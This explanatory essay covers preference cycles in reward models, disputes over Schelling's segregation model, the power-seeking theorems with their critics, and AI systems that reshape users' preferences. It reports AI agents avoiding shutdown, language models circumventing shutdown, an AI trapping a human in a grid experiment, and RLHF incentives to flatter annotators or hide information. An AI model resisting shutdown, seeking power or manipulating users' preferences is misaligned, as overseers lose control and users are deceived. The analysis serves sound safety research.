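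Other studies use AI models as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports rates of cyclic judgments of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates measure inconsistency within a single judge. A majority cycle can occur even when every judge is consistent, so the rate of majority cycles may be very different.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy and running time as voters that rank AI models. It concludes that cycles are widespread, but it counts a school or university subject as cyclic if any combination of three measures and three models forms a cycle. There are so many combinations that a subject can easily count as cyclic even if few of them form cycles. The dataset in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) is even weaker evidence of how common cycles are, because its creators selected responses whose ratings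 on different criteria formed cycles. It can still be used to test whether a model can learn cyclic preferences.

Dong and colleagues' experiments include human judgments of AI responses. As they gave the reward model more detailed information, the part of its error caused by forcing judgments into a single score grew. But this error can occur without a majority cycle. If 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C, the majority ranks A above B and B above C, yet no Bradley–Terry scores can match all three percentages.

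Ordinary training data may not show how often group preferences are cyclic. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice despite violating basic principles of voting theory. Their answer, as Dong and colleagues summarize it, is that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But one label can't show what most people would prefer. And if a different person judged each pair by coin flip, 25% of triples would appear cyclic, even if nobody had cyclic preferences and the population had no majority cycle.

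To estimate the real rate, researchers would need many people to rank the same three or more responses to each prompt in a representative set. They could then compare the number of cycles with the number expected from sampling error alone. Until someone does this, the claim that cycles make reward models fail for most prompts depends on the assumed distribution of preferences and the small number of annotators, while the theorem about when a reward model can exist does not depend on either.

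## Does Schelling's segregation result survive realistic preferences?

Random rankings make majority cycles look far more common than they are in real elections. Sociologists have argued about a similar problem in the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, one of the best-known toy models in social science. The model gives people unrealistically abrupt preferences, and in 2006 two sociologists reported that segregation nearly disappeared when they made those preferences smoother.

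### Coins on a chessboard

Schelling noted that every Chicago neighbourhood that was between 25% and 75% nonwhite in 1940 had become entirely nonwhite by 1950. He built a model to see how this might happen. *Segregation That No One Seeks* (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg 2012) describes the model with dimes and nickels on a chessboard. Each coin stands for a person from one of two groups. A person is content if at least 30% of the people on the eight surrounding squares belong to their own group. Anyone else moves to a nearby empty square, and this continues until everybody is content or nobody can find a suitable square.

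One move can set off others. Suppose three of someone's eight neighbours are from their own group. If one of the three leaves and the square stays empty, the share falls to two out of seven, or 29%. That is below the one-third this person requires, so they leave too, which may make a third person discontented. From a random start, the city usually ends up divided into large single-group blocks, although everyone would have been content to be outnumbered two to one.

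In another version of the model, the threshold is 50%. A person is equally unhappy whether their group makes up 25% or 45% of the neighbours, and equally happy whether it makes up 55% or 100%, so a graph of this preference is a single step. Everyone also has the same threshold, which simplifies the preferences further.

### Replacing the step

*Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (Bruch and Mare, 2006) tests whether the step in Schelling's preference function matters. It simulates a city of 250,000 dwellings, 15% of them empty, with equal numbers of Black and white residents who care about the racial makeup of the 24 dwellings around their own. It measures segregation with the dissimilarity index, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of either group that would have to move to spread both groups evenly across the city. *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (Easterly, 2009)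 reports an index of 0.53 for white and nonwhite Americans in 2000.

The index rose to about 0.4 when an area's appeal to residents jumped at a 50% share of their own group, but levelled off at about 0.1 when the appeal rose linearly with that share.

Bruch and Mare then used surveys that had asked people in Detroit, Los Angeles and Boston about neighbourhoods with different racial mixes. In Detroit in 1976, 71% of white respondents were willing to move to an area that was 7% Black. This fell to about 50% for an area that was 21% Black, 26% for one that was 36% Black and 16% for one that was 57% Black, with no single sharp drop. Simulations using smooth curves fitted to the survey answers also gave an index of about 0.1. Bruch and Mare concluded that neighbourhoods tip into segregation only when people have thresholds.

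### Noise and a coding error

Like the error-prone human in the off-switch game, people in these simulations sometimes chose an area they liked less. The probability of choosing an area was proportional to e^(βF), where F is the area's appeal, from 0 to 1, and a larger β makes choices less random. The main results used β = 1, so someone choosing between an area with F = 1 and one with F = 0 would pick the worse one 27% of the time.

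Bruch and Mare had also tried values of β from 5 to 55 and reported hardly any more segregation. This finding did not survive replication by van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, which the *American Journal of Sociology* published as a comment in 2009. They wrote the simulation twice, with different programmers and programming languages, and got the same results from both versions. Raising β from 1 to 55 increased the index by 0.53 for the straight line and by 0.25 for the step. As the straight line gives about 0.1 when β is 1, the approximate levels are:

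| | β = 1 | β = 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Step at 50% | 0.21 | 0.46 |

With little noise, the smoother preference produced more segregation than the step function. Both preferences gave a segregation index above 0.36 whenever β was above 3, and Bruch and Mare had called 0.36 a high level.

The surveys also suggested that β = 1 was much too low. In the curve for white respondents in Los Angeles and Boston, βF rises by about 11.5 between an area with no white residents and an all-white one, compared with 1 in the main straight-line simulation. When van de Rijt and colleagues simulated a city using preferences from this survey, it too became more segregated than it had with Schelling's step function.

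In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare acknowledged an error in their code and published corrected results. They accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation, but maintained that the shape of preferences matters.

### A city with two neighbourhoods

A simpler model, which Bruch and Mare had put in an appendix, shows why noise makes such a difference. A city has two neighbourhoods and two groups of equal size, blue and green. Let m be the share of the blue group that lives in the first neighbourhood, and suppose the same share of the green group lives in the second. Then m is also the blue share of the first neighbourhood's residents. Everyone chooses again in each round, and a neighbourhood's appeal rises in a straight line with the share of one's own group. Van de Rijt and colleagues reduce this model to one equation, which can be written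 as

m(t+1) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2m(t) − 1))),

where t counts the rounds. Suppose the city starts out completely segregated, so m is 1. If β is 1, m falls to 0.73, 0.61 and 0.56 in the first three rounds and then approaches 0.5, an even mix. If β is 3, it falls to 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 and stays near 0.93.

When the city is close to an even mix, each round multiplies the blue share's distance from 50% by about β/2. A blue share of 52% therefore falls to about 51% in the next round if β = 1, but rises to about 53% and keeps growing if β = 3. An even mix is the only stable outcome when β is at most 2. When β is above 2, an even mix is unstable, and each group ends up concentrated in one neighbourhood.

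Now give everyone a step at 50% instead. People then care only about which neighbourhood has a majority of their own group, so m goes straight to 1/(1 + exp(−β)) and stays there. Starting from complete segregation, the long-run values of m are:

| β | Straight line | Step at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

The shape of people's preferences has a large effect on segregation when their choices are noisy, but almost no effect otherwise. We therefore cannot predict whether a city will be segregated just from knowing that people respond smoothly to their neighbours.

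### What remained in dispute

Both sides agreed on why the shape of preferences matters at low β. Suppose a few people move by mistake into an area where the other group dominates. If preferences are smooth, their arrival makes the area slightly more attractive to others in their group, so more follow and the mistakes build up. If preferences have a step, the area is still below the threshold, so its appeal doesn't change.

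At high β, van de Rijt and colleagues had found more segregation with the straight line than with the step. Bruch and Mare replied that this was because the simulations stopped after a million time steps. In longer runs, the straight-line city reached its maximum after about 3 million time steps, and the step city gradually caught up. On this account, the shape of preferences at high β affects how fast a city segregates but not how far. Someone with a step at 50% who lives in an area where 60% of people share their group has no reason to look for one with 80%. Only people still in a local minority add to segregation by moving, and their number falls over time.

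Bruch and Mare also disagreed with van de Rijt and colleagues about what the noise represents. For Bruch and Mare, it includes everything the model leaves out, such as air quality or distance to the beach, and differences in how much people care about these things. Van de Rijt and colleagues object that such attractions last. A family that puts up with an unwelcome mix of neighbours to live near work will stay there, whereas someone in the simulation who landed in the same area by chance is likely to move again. Treating lasting attractions as fresh randomness at every move could therefore overstate how much they integrate a city.

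### People who prefer mixed neighbourhoods

Pancs and Vriend (2003) showed that segregation can arise even if everyone strictly prefers a perfect mix. Van de Rijt and colleagues give an example in which an area's appeal is 1 if half the residents share a person's group, 0 if none do and 0.25 if all do, and changes linearly in between. An area with 40% from the person's own group then has an appeal of 0.80, and one with 60% has 0.85. Moving from the first to the second makes the person slightly better off but makes both areas less mixed. In their simulations, less noise led to more segregation in this population if the runs were long enough.

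*Behavioral and Topological Heterogeneities in Network Versions of Schelling's Segregation Model* (Deter and Sayama, 2024) describes later work by Grauwin and colleagues, who studied a model with separate neighbourhoods. They found no segregation when people disliked being in the majority and in the minority equally, but any preference for the majority produced it.

Bruch and Mare objected that this preference has an unrealistically sharp peak, since residents are fully satisfied only with an exact 50–50 split, which one new arrival would upset. In the Detroit survey, at least 85% of Black respondents were willing to live anywhere between 29% and 86% white. With a range this wide, a few arrivals or departures give hardly anyone a reason to leave, so mixed areas tend to stay mixed. In the corrected simulations, the index was only about 0.1 if both groups had the Black respondents' preferences,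 but very high if both had the white respondents' preferences. Whether a preference for diversity keeps a city mixed therefore depends on details that a survey can measure.

Muldoon and colleagues went further and modeled three groups whose members preferred to be outnumbered. Each person was content only if their own group made up no more than a third of the people they could see. When people saw only their immediate surroundings, any clusters were tiny and temporary, and when they saw the whole city there was no segregation. Large clusters formed when people could see an intermediate distance. Members of a group who live close together see nearly the same area, so they tend to reach the same judgment about whether to stay. Muldoon and colleagues doubt that any real population has such preferences, but their result is a reason not to infer what residents want from a map of where they live.

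### Different rules and different people

Schelling models often differ in how people search for a new home and when they accept one. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) simulated 54 versions of these rules and found three patterns. In 14 versions, the city became segregated once the threshold passed a certain point, usually between 35% and 50%. In another 20, it also became segregated but mixed again at higher thresholds. In 10 versions it stayed mixed at every threshold, and in the last 10 the pattern depended on how far people searched.

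Oddly, a city can become more mixed when people demand more neighbours like themselves, because of the step in their preferences. If everyone insists on 80% similar neighbours, a randomly mixed city may have no vacancy that satisfies anyone, so people who accept only a satisfactory home never move. People who accept any vacancy keep moving at random and never settle. When Boke and colleagues let people move somewhere better but not yet satisfactory, both failures disappeared and the city segregated. The step had prevented segregation here, the opposite of what Bruch and Mare first reported.

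Schelling's low threshold of about 30% also depends on small neighbourhoods. In an evenly mixed random city, about 14% of people with eight neighbours have fewer than 30% from their own group, which is enough to start a chain of moves. When people care about 157 neighbours, the average in some of Boke and colleagues' simulations, almost nobody has so few from their own group.

Differences in tolerance between people usually reduce segregation. The smooth survey curves may come from people with sharp limits at different levels. *Modeling individual-level heterogeneity in racial residential segregation* (2012), by Xie and Zhou, reinterprets the survey answers as evidence that tolerance varies widely, and predicts less segregation than if everyone were equally tolerant. The answers can't show whether each person has a sharp limit, because a yes-or-no question turns even a gradual preference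 into a cut-off.

Deter and Sayama used a similar spread of tolerances, also based on the Detroit survey. About 10% of people accepted less than 7% of neighbours from the other group, while 27% accepted 57% or more. Tolerant people can stay when others leave, which helps stop the chain of departures. Segregation was lower than when everyone had the average tolerance, and it fell further when some people had many more neighbours than others.

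An exception occurred when one group made up only 30% of the population. Uniform tolerance then led to less segregation than varied tolerance. Some members of the smaller group remained isolated among the larger one because no vacancy was acceptable to them. The index counted this as mixing, although these people wanted to leave.

### Tipping in real cities

Easterly tested a different model of Schelling's, which follows a single neighbourhood. Each white person has their own minimum share of white neighbours. Let G(w) be the fraction of white people who would accept a neighbourhood that is w white. If white people get the first offer of every home and others take what they refuse, the white share changes by

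G(w) − w.

In one of Easterly's illustrations, the minimum white share that white people will accept in their neighbourhood follows a bell curve with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a neighbourhood is 80% white, only 69% of white people would accept it, so the white share falls to 69%. It then drops to 28% and soon approaches zero. If the neighbourhood is 90% white, 93% would accept it, and the share climbs towards 99%. The tipping point is a white share of 86%.

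If American neighbourhoods worked this way, mixed ones should have lost white residents faster than those that were almost entirely white. Easterly found in census data from 1970 to 2000 that the almost entirely white neighbourhoods lost them faster. The white share fell by at least 50 percentage points in nearly 10% of neighbourhoods, but the model did not predict which ones.

David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein did find tipping in the same data. They allowed each metropolitan area its own tipping point and looked for a sudden change there. For Chicago in the 1970s, they put the point at a minority share of 5.7%, beyond which growth in the white population was about 30 percentage points lower. Easterly notes that this method tests only whether neighbourhoods are unstable near the tipping point, while the model also predicts what happens in neighbourhoods far from it.

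The apparent tipping also combined several processes, according to Davis, Easton and Thies (2025) in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*. They divided neighbourhoods in more than 100 metropolitan areas by location. In the suburbs, most of the effect came from white people moving into areas far from minority populations, rather than leaving mixed areas. Urban areas far from minority clusters showed no clear tipping in the first two decades and only a little in the third. Next to those clusters, the effect averaged about 5%, although most of the drastic change happened there.

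Racial change happened mostly at the edges of existing clusters. This fits Schelling's chessboard better than the model of an isolated neighbourhood, because on the chessboard people also care about who lives just beyond their own small area. Davis and colleagues therefore support the idea that people respond to nearby areas, but they find that tipping explains much less than earlier research suggested.

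Even a close match between the chessboard and a real map would not show that mild preferences caused the segregation, because income differences and discrimination by estate agents and lenders can also separate groups. The cause matters legally in the United States, where courts often require evidence that law or official policy caused segregation before they order a remedy. Deter and Sayama report that the idea of segregation through individual choices has been an important factor in court decisions. Schelling's model can show that mild preferences might have been enough to segregate a particular city, but showing that they were the cause requires evidence about that city.

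## What do results averaged over random goals say about real AI systems?

Schelling's model gives everyone a known, simple preference. Researchers often don't know what goals future AI systems will have, so some ask what an agent would do under most possible goals.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro argued for it informally in 2008, as did Nick Bostrom in 2012. Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of it into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) and presented the final version at a conference in 2021.

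### One way to stop and three ways to carry on

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The first shuts it down for good. The second lets it choose one of three rooms and stay there for good. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, it will choose whichever of these four end states has the highest reward. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second button is optimal three times in four.

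The theorems don't depend on drawing rewards at random. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to the agent and the three rooms are worth 5, 2 and 0, so the agent shuts itself down. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. For any four different numbers, the highest is split between shutdown and the rooms in the same way.

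More generally, suppose the outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. Under some further conditions, Turner and colleagues prove that, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. They apply a version of this result to the video game Pac-Man. If moving left means dying at once and moving right keeps thousands of later endings available, most reward functions favour moving right, although most of them don't resemble the game's score.

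Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is how much the agent values reward one step later compared with reward now. The average is over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2. An agent that can still choose among three rooms has a power of 3/4, because the highest of three such draws averages 3/4.

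This definition of power doesn't guarantee that seeking power is optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 rather than 2/3) is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

### What "most" counts

Impartial culture made majority cycles look common, but critics could answer that real voters' preferences are not distributed that way. The power-seeking theorems are harder to dismiss on these grounds because they apply to any belief about the agent's goals. Suppose we are 99% sure that the agent values only shutdown, and we divide the remaining 1% equally among the three rooms. That belief has four rearrangements, counting the original, and three of them put the 99% on a room. Whatever belief we start with, no more than half of its rearrangements will favour shutdown.

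But the theorem is consistent with the original belief, under which the agent shuts down 99% of the time. "Most" refers to rearrangements of goals, not to AI systems that anyone is likely to build. Similarly, nearly every rearrangement of the notches on a house key would fail to open the door, but the actual key works because someone cut it to fit.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count all rearrangements of a reward function equally, although some may be more likely than others. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

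### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the argument doesn't require an optimal agent. It is enough that the agent's decision-making is retargetable, which roughly means that swapping the numbers the agent works from can redirect its choice.

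Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, eating a cherry or eating an apple. If an optimal agent gives death the highest utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry instead. The same swap also redirects an agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility, if that outcome was death. For each utility function that leads either agent to death, we can keep it alive in two ways, by swapping death's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's. An agent that makes the same move whatever its utility function is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

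The extension also shows that if the larger set of outcomes offers n separate ways to redirect the choice, at least n times as many rearrangements favour it as favour the smaller set. The 2021 theorems guaranteed only that at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one.

The effect of rearranging an agent's rewards depends on what the rewards are attached to, as an example from the game *Montezuma's Revenge* shows. Suppose the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump, and will die unless its first move is down a ladder. If the rewards are attached to the moves themselves, rearranging them favours the other four moves by four to one, so the player dies under most rearrangements. If the rewards are attached to where the player ends up later, most rearrangements favour going down and staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli warn readers not to confuse the two kinds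 of rearrangement. To know which kind describes a trained system, we would need to know what its choices respond to.

The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network the agent can never leave, made up of many harmless internal states such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine such states and there are still three rooms, a random agent's favourite of the twelve end states is in Dreamland 75% of the time, which reverses the original result.

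Thorstad argues that this poses a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much the same in every state, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do. A defender could reply that the rooms, unlike the sheep, differ in ways an agent might care about. This seems right, but it relies on information about what agents are likely to care about, and the theorems were supposed to hold without that information.

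### A human and an AI on a grid

The theorems concern one agent, so they don't show whether an agent that seeks power would take it from anyone else. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied this in experiments with two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI.

The first of these used a 3×3 grid. Each agent could be in any cell, including the one the other agent was in, so there were 81 joint states. Harris gave each agent a random reward between 0 and 1 for every joint state, and could adjust how strongly the two agents' rewards were correlated. The human agent first learned its best behaviour while the AI moved at random. Harris then froze the human's behaviour and trained the AI against it. He averaged over many pairs of reward functions to calculate each agent's power in each joint state.

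When the two agents had identical rewards, they had identical power in every state, because they always received the same reward at the same time. The human even had slightly more power when the AI was in the central cell and the human was in a corner than when their positions were reversed. When their rewards were independent, the states that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. Harris calls this instrumental misalignment by default.

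Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, repeated the experiment with independent rewards in a maze of 31 cells. They also tried a version in which the agents could not share a cell and so could block each other. The correlations between the two agents' power were:

| Setting | Rewards | Correlation in power |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grid | Identical | 1 |
| 3×3 grid | Independent | about −0.5 |
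| Maze, short-sighted agents | Independent | −0.54 |
| Maze, far-sighted agents | Independent | −0.32 |
| Maze with blocking, short-sighted agents | Independent | −0.45 |
| Maze with blocking, far-sighted agents | Independent | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost options when they were next to each other and so both did better apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, because the AI gained power in positions where it could trap the human in a dead end.

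The agents on the 3×3 grid had unrelated goals and could pass straight through each other, but they still came into conflict because each agent's reward depended on where both of them were. Whenever the AI moved, it changed the human's reward. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, the AI's position would have made no difference to the human's power, and the correlation would have been zero. People and AI systems may well affect each other's goals in this way, for example if both need the same land or electricity, but this is an assumption of the experiment.

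Harris also estimated how similar the goals must be to avoid conflict. When the two agents had the same reward function 20% of the time and independent ones otherwise, the correlation in power rose to about zero. Harris notes that this figure depends strongly on how the two cases are mixed. A correlation can also mislead as a measure of alignment. Two agents may agree about nearly every state, but if the AI's favourite state is the human's least favourite, the AI will still try to reach it.

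The set-up favours the AI, which knows everything relevant about the human's behaviour, while the human never adapts to the AI. Harris describes this as a model of the extreme case in which AI systems learn far faster than people, and acknowledges that it reveals little about agents with incomplete information or evenly matched opponents.

### Are trained goals anything like random goals?

If an AI system's goals were independent of ours, we could learn nothing about them from knowing what people want. Independence is a poor description of a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing and then on human feedback. The experiments with independent goals are better read as showing what might happen if training had no effect on an AI system's goals.

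Thorstad makes a similar objection to counting rearrangements. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us someone who would rather rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions, most rearrangements give the highest value to a crime. But a longer list of crimes doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one, because people don't get their values by shuffling numbers among actions. Thorstad argues that, likewise, an AI system that can learn about morality and has reasonable though imperfect training isn't merely lucky if it prefers shutting down to harming people.

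To support the claim that language models have some moral understanding, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a system will act. In the shutdown experiment described earlier, several language models sometimes circumvented a shutdown to finish their work.

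*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a small error in the reward function can also produce a harmful goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, but then has to wait about 100 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 1 per step. If its designers mistakenly also give it 5 per step for holding a tool that helps it reach the goal, it will get more reward by holding the tool forever and never reaching the goal. This argument starts from a plausible mistake by designers who are trying to get the reward right, not from a random goal, so the objection about the house key doesn't apply. It still assumes that the agent maximizes its reward.

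Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney uses random goals to represent our ignorance, and does not argue that real AI systems will have goals close to random. In this argument, random goals show a default tendency, and the danger is that it is hard to be sure training has removed it. Tarsney is unsure how hard that will be.

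### How much power, and over whom?

Even an agent that finds power useful may not seize it. Thorstad points out that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems show that most rearranged goals favour keeping options open, including by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go further and accumulate resources at others' expense. To support fears of a catastrophe, the theorems would have to show that AI systems are likely to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

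Power in their sense is also compatible with good intentions. An agent that wants to save the whales has more power when it is in a better position to save them. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they will accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody loses anything by it. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power does tend to limit another's.

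Tarsney asked how much can be said about power without specific assumptions about rewards or the environment. His random agents maximize expected utility, and any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. If one choice offers such an agent everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to take the first choice. If the first choice expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it.

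Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no answer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The better option depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

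| | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are expected utilities, with 1 for an outcome the agent likes and 0 for any other. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. To predict the choice here, we would again need a preference distribution, which tells us how common each kind of agent is.

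The problem matters less if an AI system has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. In a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little. So the theorems are most informative about AI systems that could plausibly gain nearly absolute power, and people disagree about whether we will ever face that situation.

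### Turner's reassessment

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from the theorems, suggesting on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a powerful AI system would cause catastrophe if it maximized almost any objective function.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in an online discussion that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.) An optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, so Ngo thought it was a different phenomenon from intelligence, not a simplified version. Ngo also argued that the goals a system learns may be very different from the reward function used to train it. Neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan towards distant goals.

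Turner replied at the time that a physicist who starts with a spherical cow can add the important details later. Ngo answered that this cow was so heavy it would tear a hole in spacetime before it rolled downhill. Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right and that not listening had been "a serious error".

Turner now thinks the 2021 paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained system pursues. Reward determines how the network changes during training, but the network does not necessarily learn to pursue reward. A system rewarded for winning games might learn to pursue winning, to pursue something that usually goes with winning, or to follow habits that involve no goal. A footnote in the 2022 paper makes the same point.

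Turner still finds the mathematics interesting as a description of what follows from goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan. He also thinks the 2022 results have some chance of applying to realistic systems, because they don't require optimal behaviour. Whether they apply depends on what the system learns in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the importance of power-seeking results, accepts that it is an open question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

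Without making any forecast, defenders can still use the theorems to refute the claim that an agent would need human-like drives to resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues were partly answering researchers, such as Yann LeCun, who suspected that worries about power-seeking AI come from imagining machines as people. The agent with two buttons doesn't fear death or wish to dominate anyone, but if its highest reward is in one of the rooms, it avoids shutdown because it can't get to the room otherwise. Neither Thorstad's objections nor Ngo's affect this argument. But the argument needs only one such agent, as did Russell's remark about fetching the coffee, and not an average over random goals.

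## What goes wrong when preferences are assumed to stay fixed?

Each agent in the power-seeking theorems keeps the same goal for as long as it acts. People's preferences are usually modeled as fixed too. But if an AI system gets reward for satisfying people and can also change what they want, it may get the most reward by making them easier to satisfy.

### Making someone easier to please

Suppose an app shows Ana either news or celebrity gossip in each of two months. At first she values a month of news at 6 and a month of gossip at 3. A month of gossip changes her tastes, so that she then values gossip at 10 and news at 2. A month of news leaves her tastes as they were. The app's best plan depends on which of Ana's preferences its designers use to score it:

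| Scored by | News both months | Gossip both months |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Her preferences at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Her preferences in the second month | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

If the designers use Ana's initial preferences, the app does best by showing news. With either of the other methods, it does best by showing gossip, even though she initially preferred news. This can happen without the app intending to manipulate her, because training favours whatever scores highest.

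Scoring an AI by a user's initial preferences can rule out influence that seems desirable. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but Ana is now choosing between television (in place of news) and piano practice (in place of gossip). She prefers television at first, but after a month of practice she loves the piano. An AI tutor scored by her initial preferences would never suggest a lesson. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a new story can likewise make the influence in their own examples seem desirable, even though the mathematics hasn't changed.

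### Eight ways to score a system

Carroll and colleagues start from a Markov decision process and add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and each value of θ has its own reward function. If no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, someone must decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this:

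| Objective | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
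| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, with no influence on how they develop | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, one step at a time | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | Preferences the designers consider correct | Designers must decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | All preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

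Even scoring by initial preferences can push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant scored by his initial preferences urges him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he is.

ParetoUD would protect Ana from the gossip app. If she would read the news without the app, any plan that includes gossip is worse by her initial preferences, so the app would not be allowed to show her gossip. But the same rule would stop the tutor from suggesting the piano.

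Making a system more short-sighted helps only with some kinds of influence. Switching Ana to gossip loses 3 points in the first month and gains 4 in every later month. If it gained only 0.1 a month, it would take more than 30 further months to produce a net gain. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than anything achievable without it, a system scored in real time will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. Clickbait, by contrast, attracts clicks today and erodes users' trust later, so a short-sighted system uses it and a far-sighted one may not.

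Recommender systems trained on clicks roughly optimize real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF for language models to optimizing final reward, because annotators judge responses after reading them. This creates an incentive for the model to flatter annotators or hide information from them.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know every reward function and how each action changes it, so better data about people wouldn't remove the problem. Their framework has no direct way to express preferences about how one's preferences change, and adding one might help. Ana might not mind picking up a taste for gossip from her friends, but might object to an app giving her one.

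### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences would be the wrong target for a general-purpose AI system even if they were easier to pin down. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and may have no settled way to trade one value against another. Expected utility theory describes how to satisfy preferences but gives no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems instead follow norms that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people affected. Such norms might let an AI tutor change what a student enjoys but forbid a shopping assistant from doing the same to a customer.

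Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough to give an assistant a separate reward function for each task. Suppose it gets a reward of 9 for summarizing an article and 5 for helping to write one. If it adds up its rewards across tasks, it gains 4 by persuading a user who wants to write an article to ask for a summary instead. One possible remedy is an assistant that doesn't rank outcomes involving different sequences of tasks, so it has no reason to steer the user towards one sequence. They say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

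Role-based norms still require a hard judgment about which kinds of influence a good tutor may have. AI systems could also change people's norms. But people can debate a rule for tutors before anyone uses the system, without knowing what each student will want in ten years.

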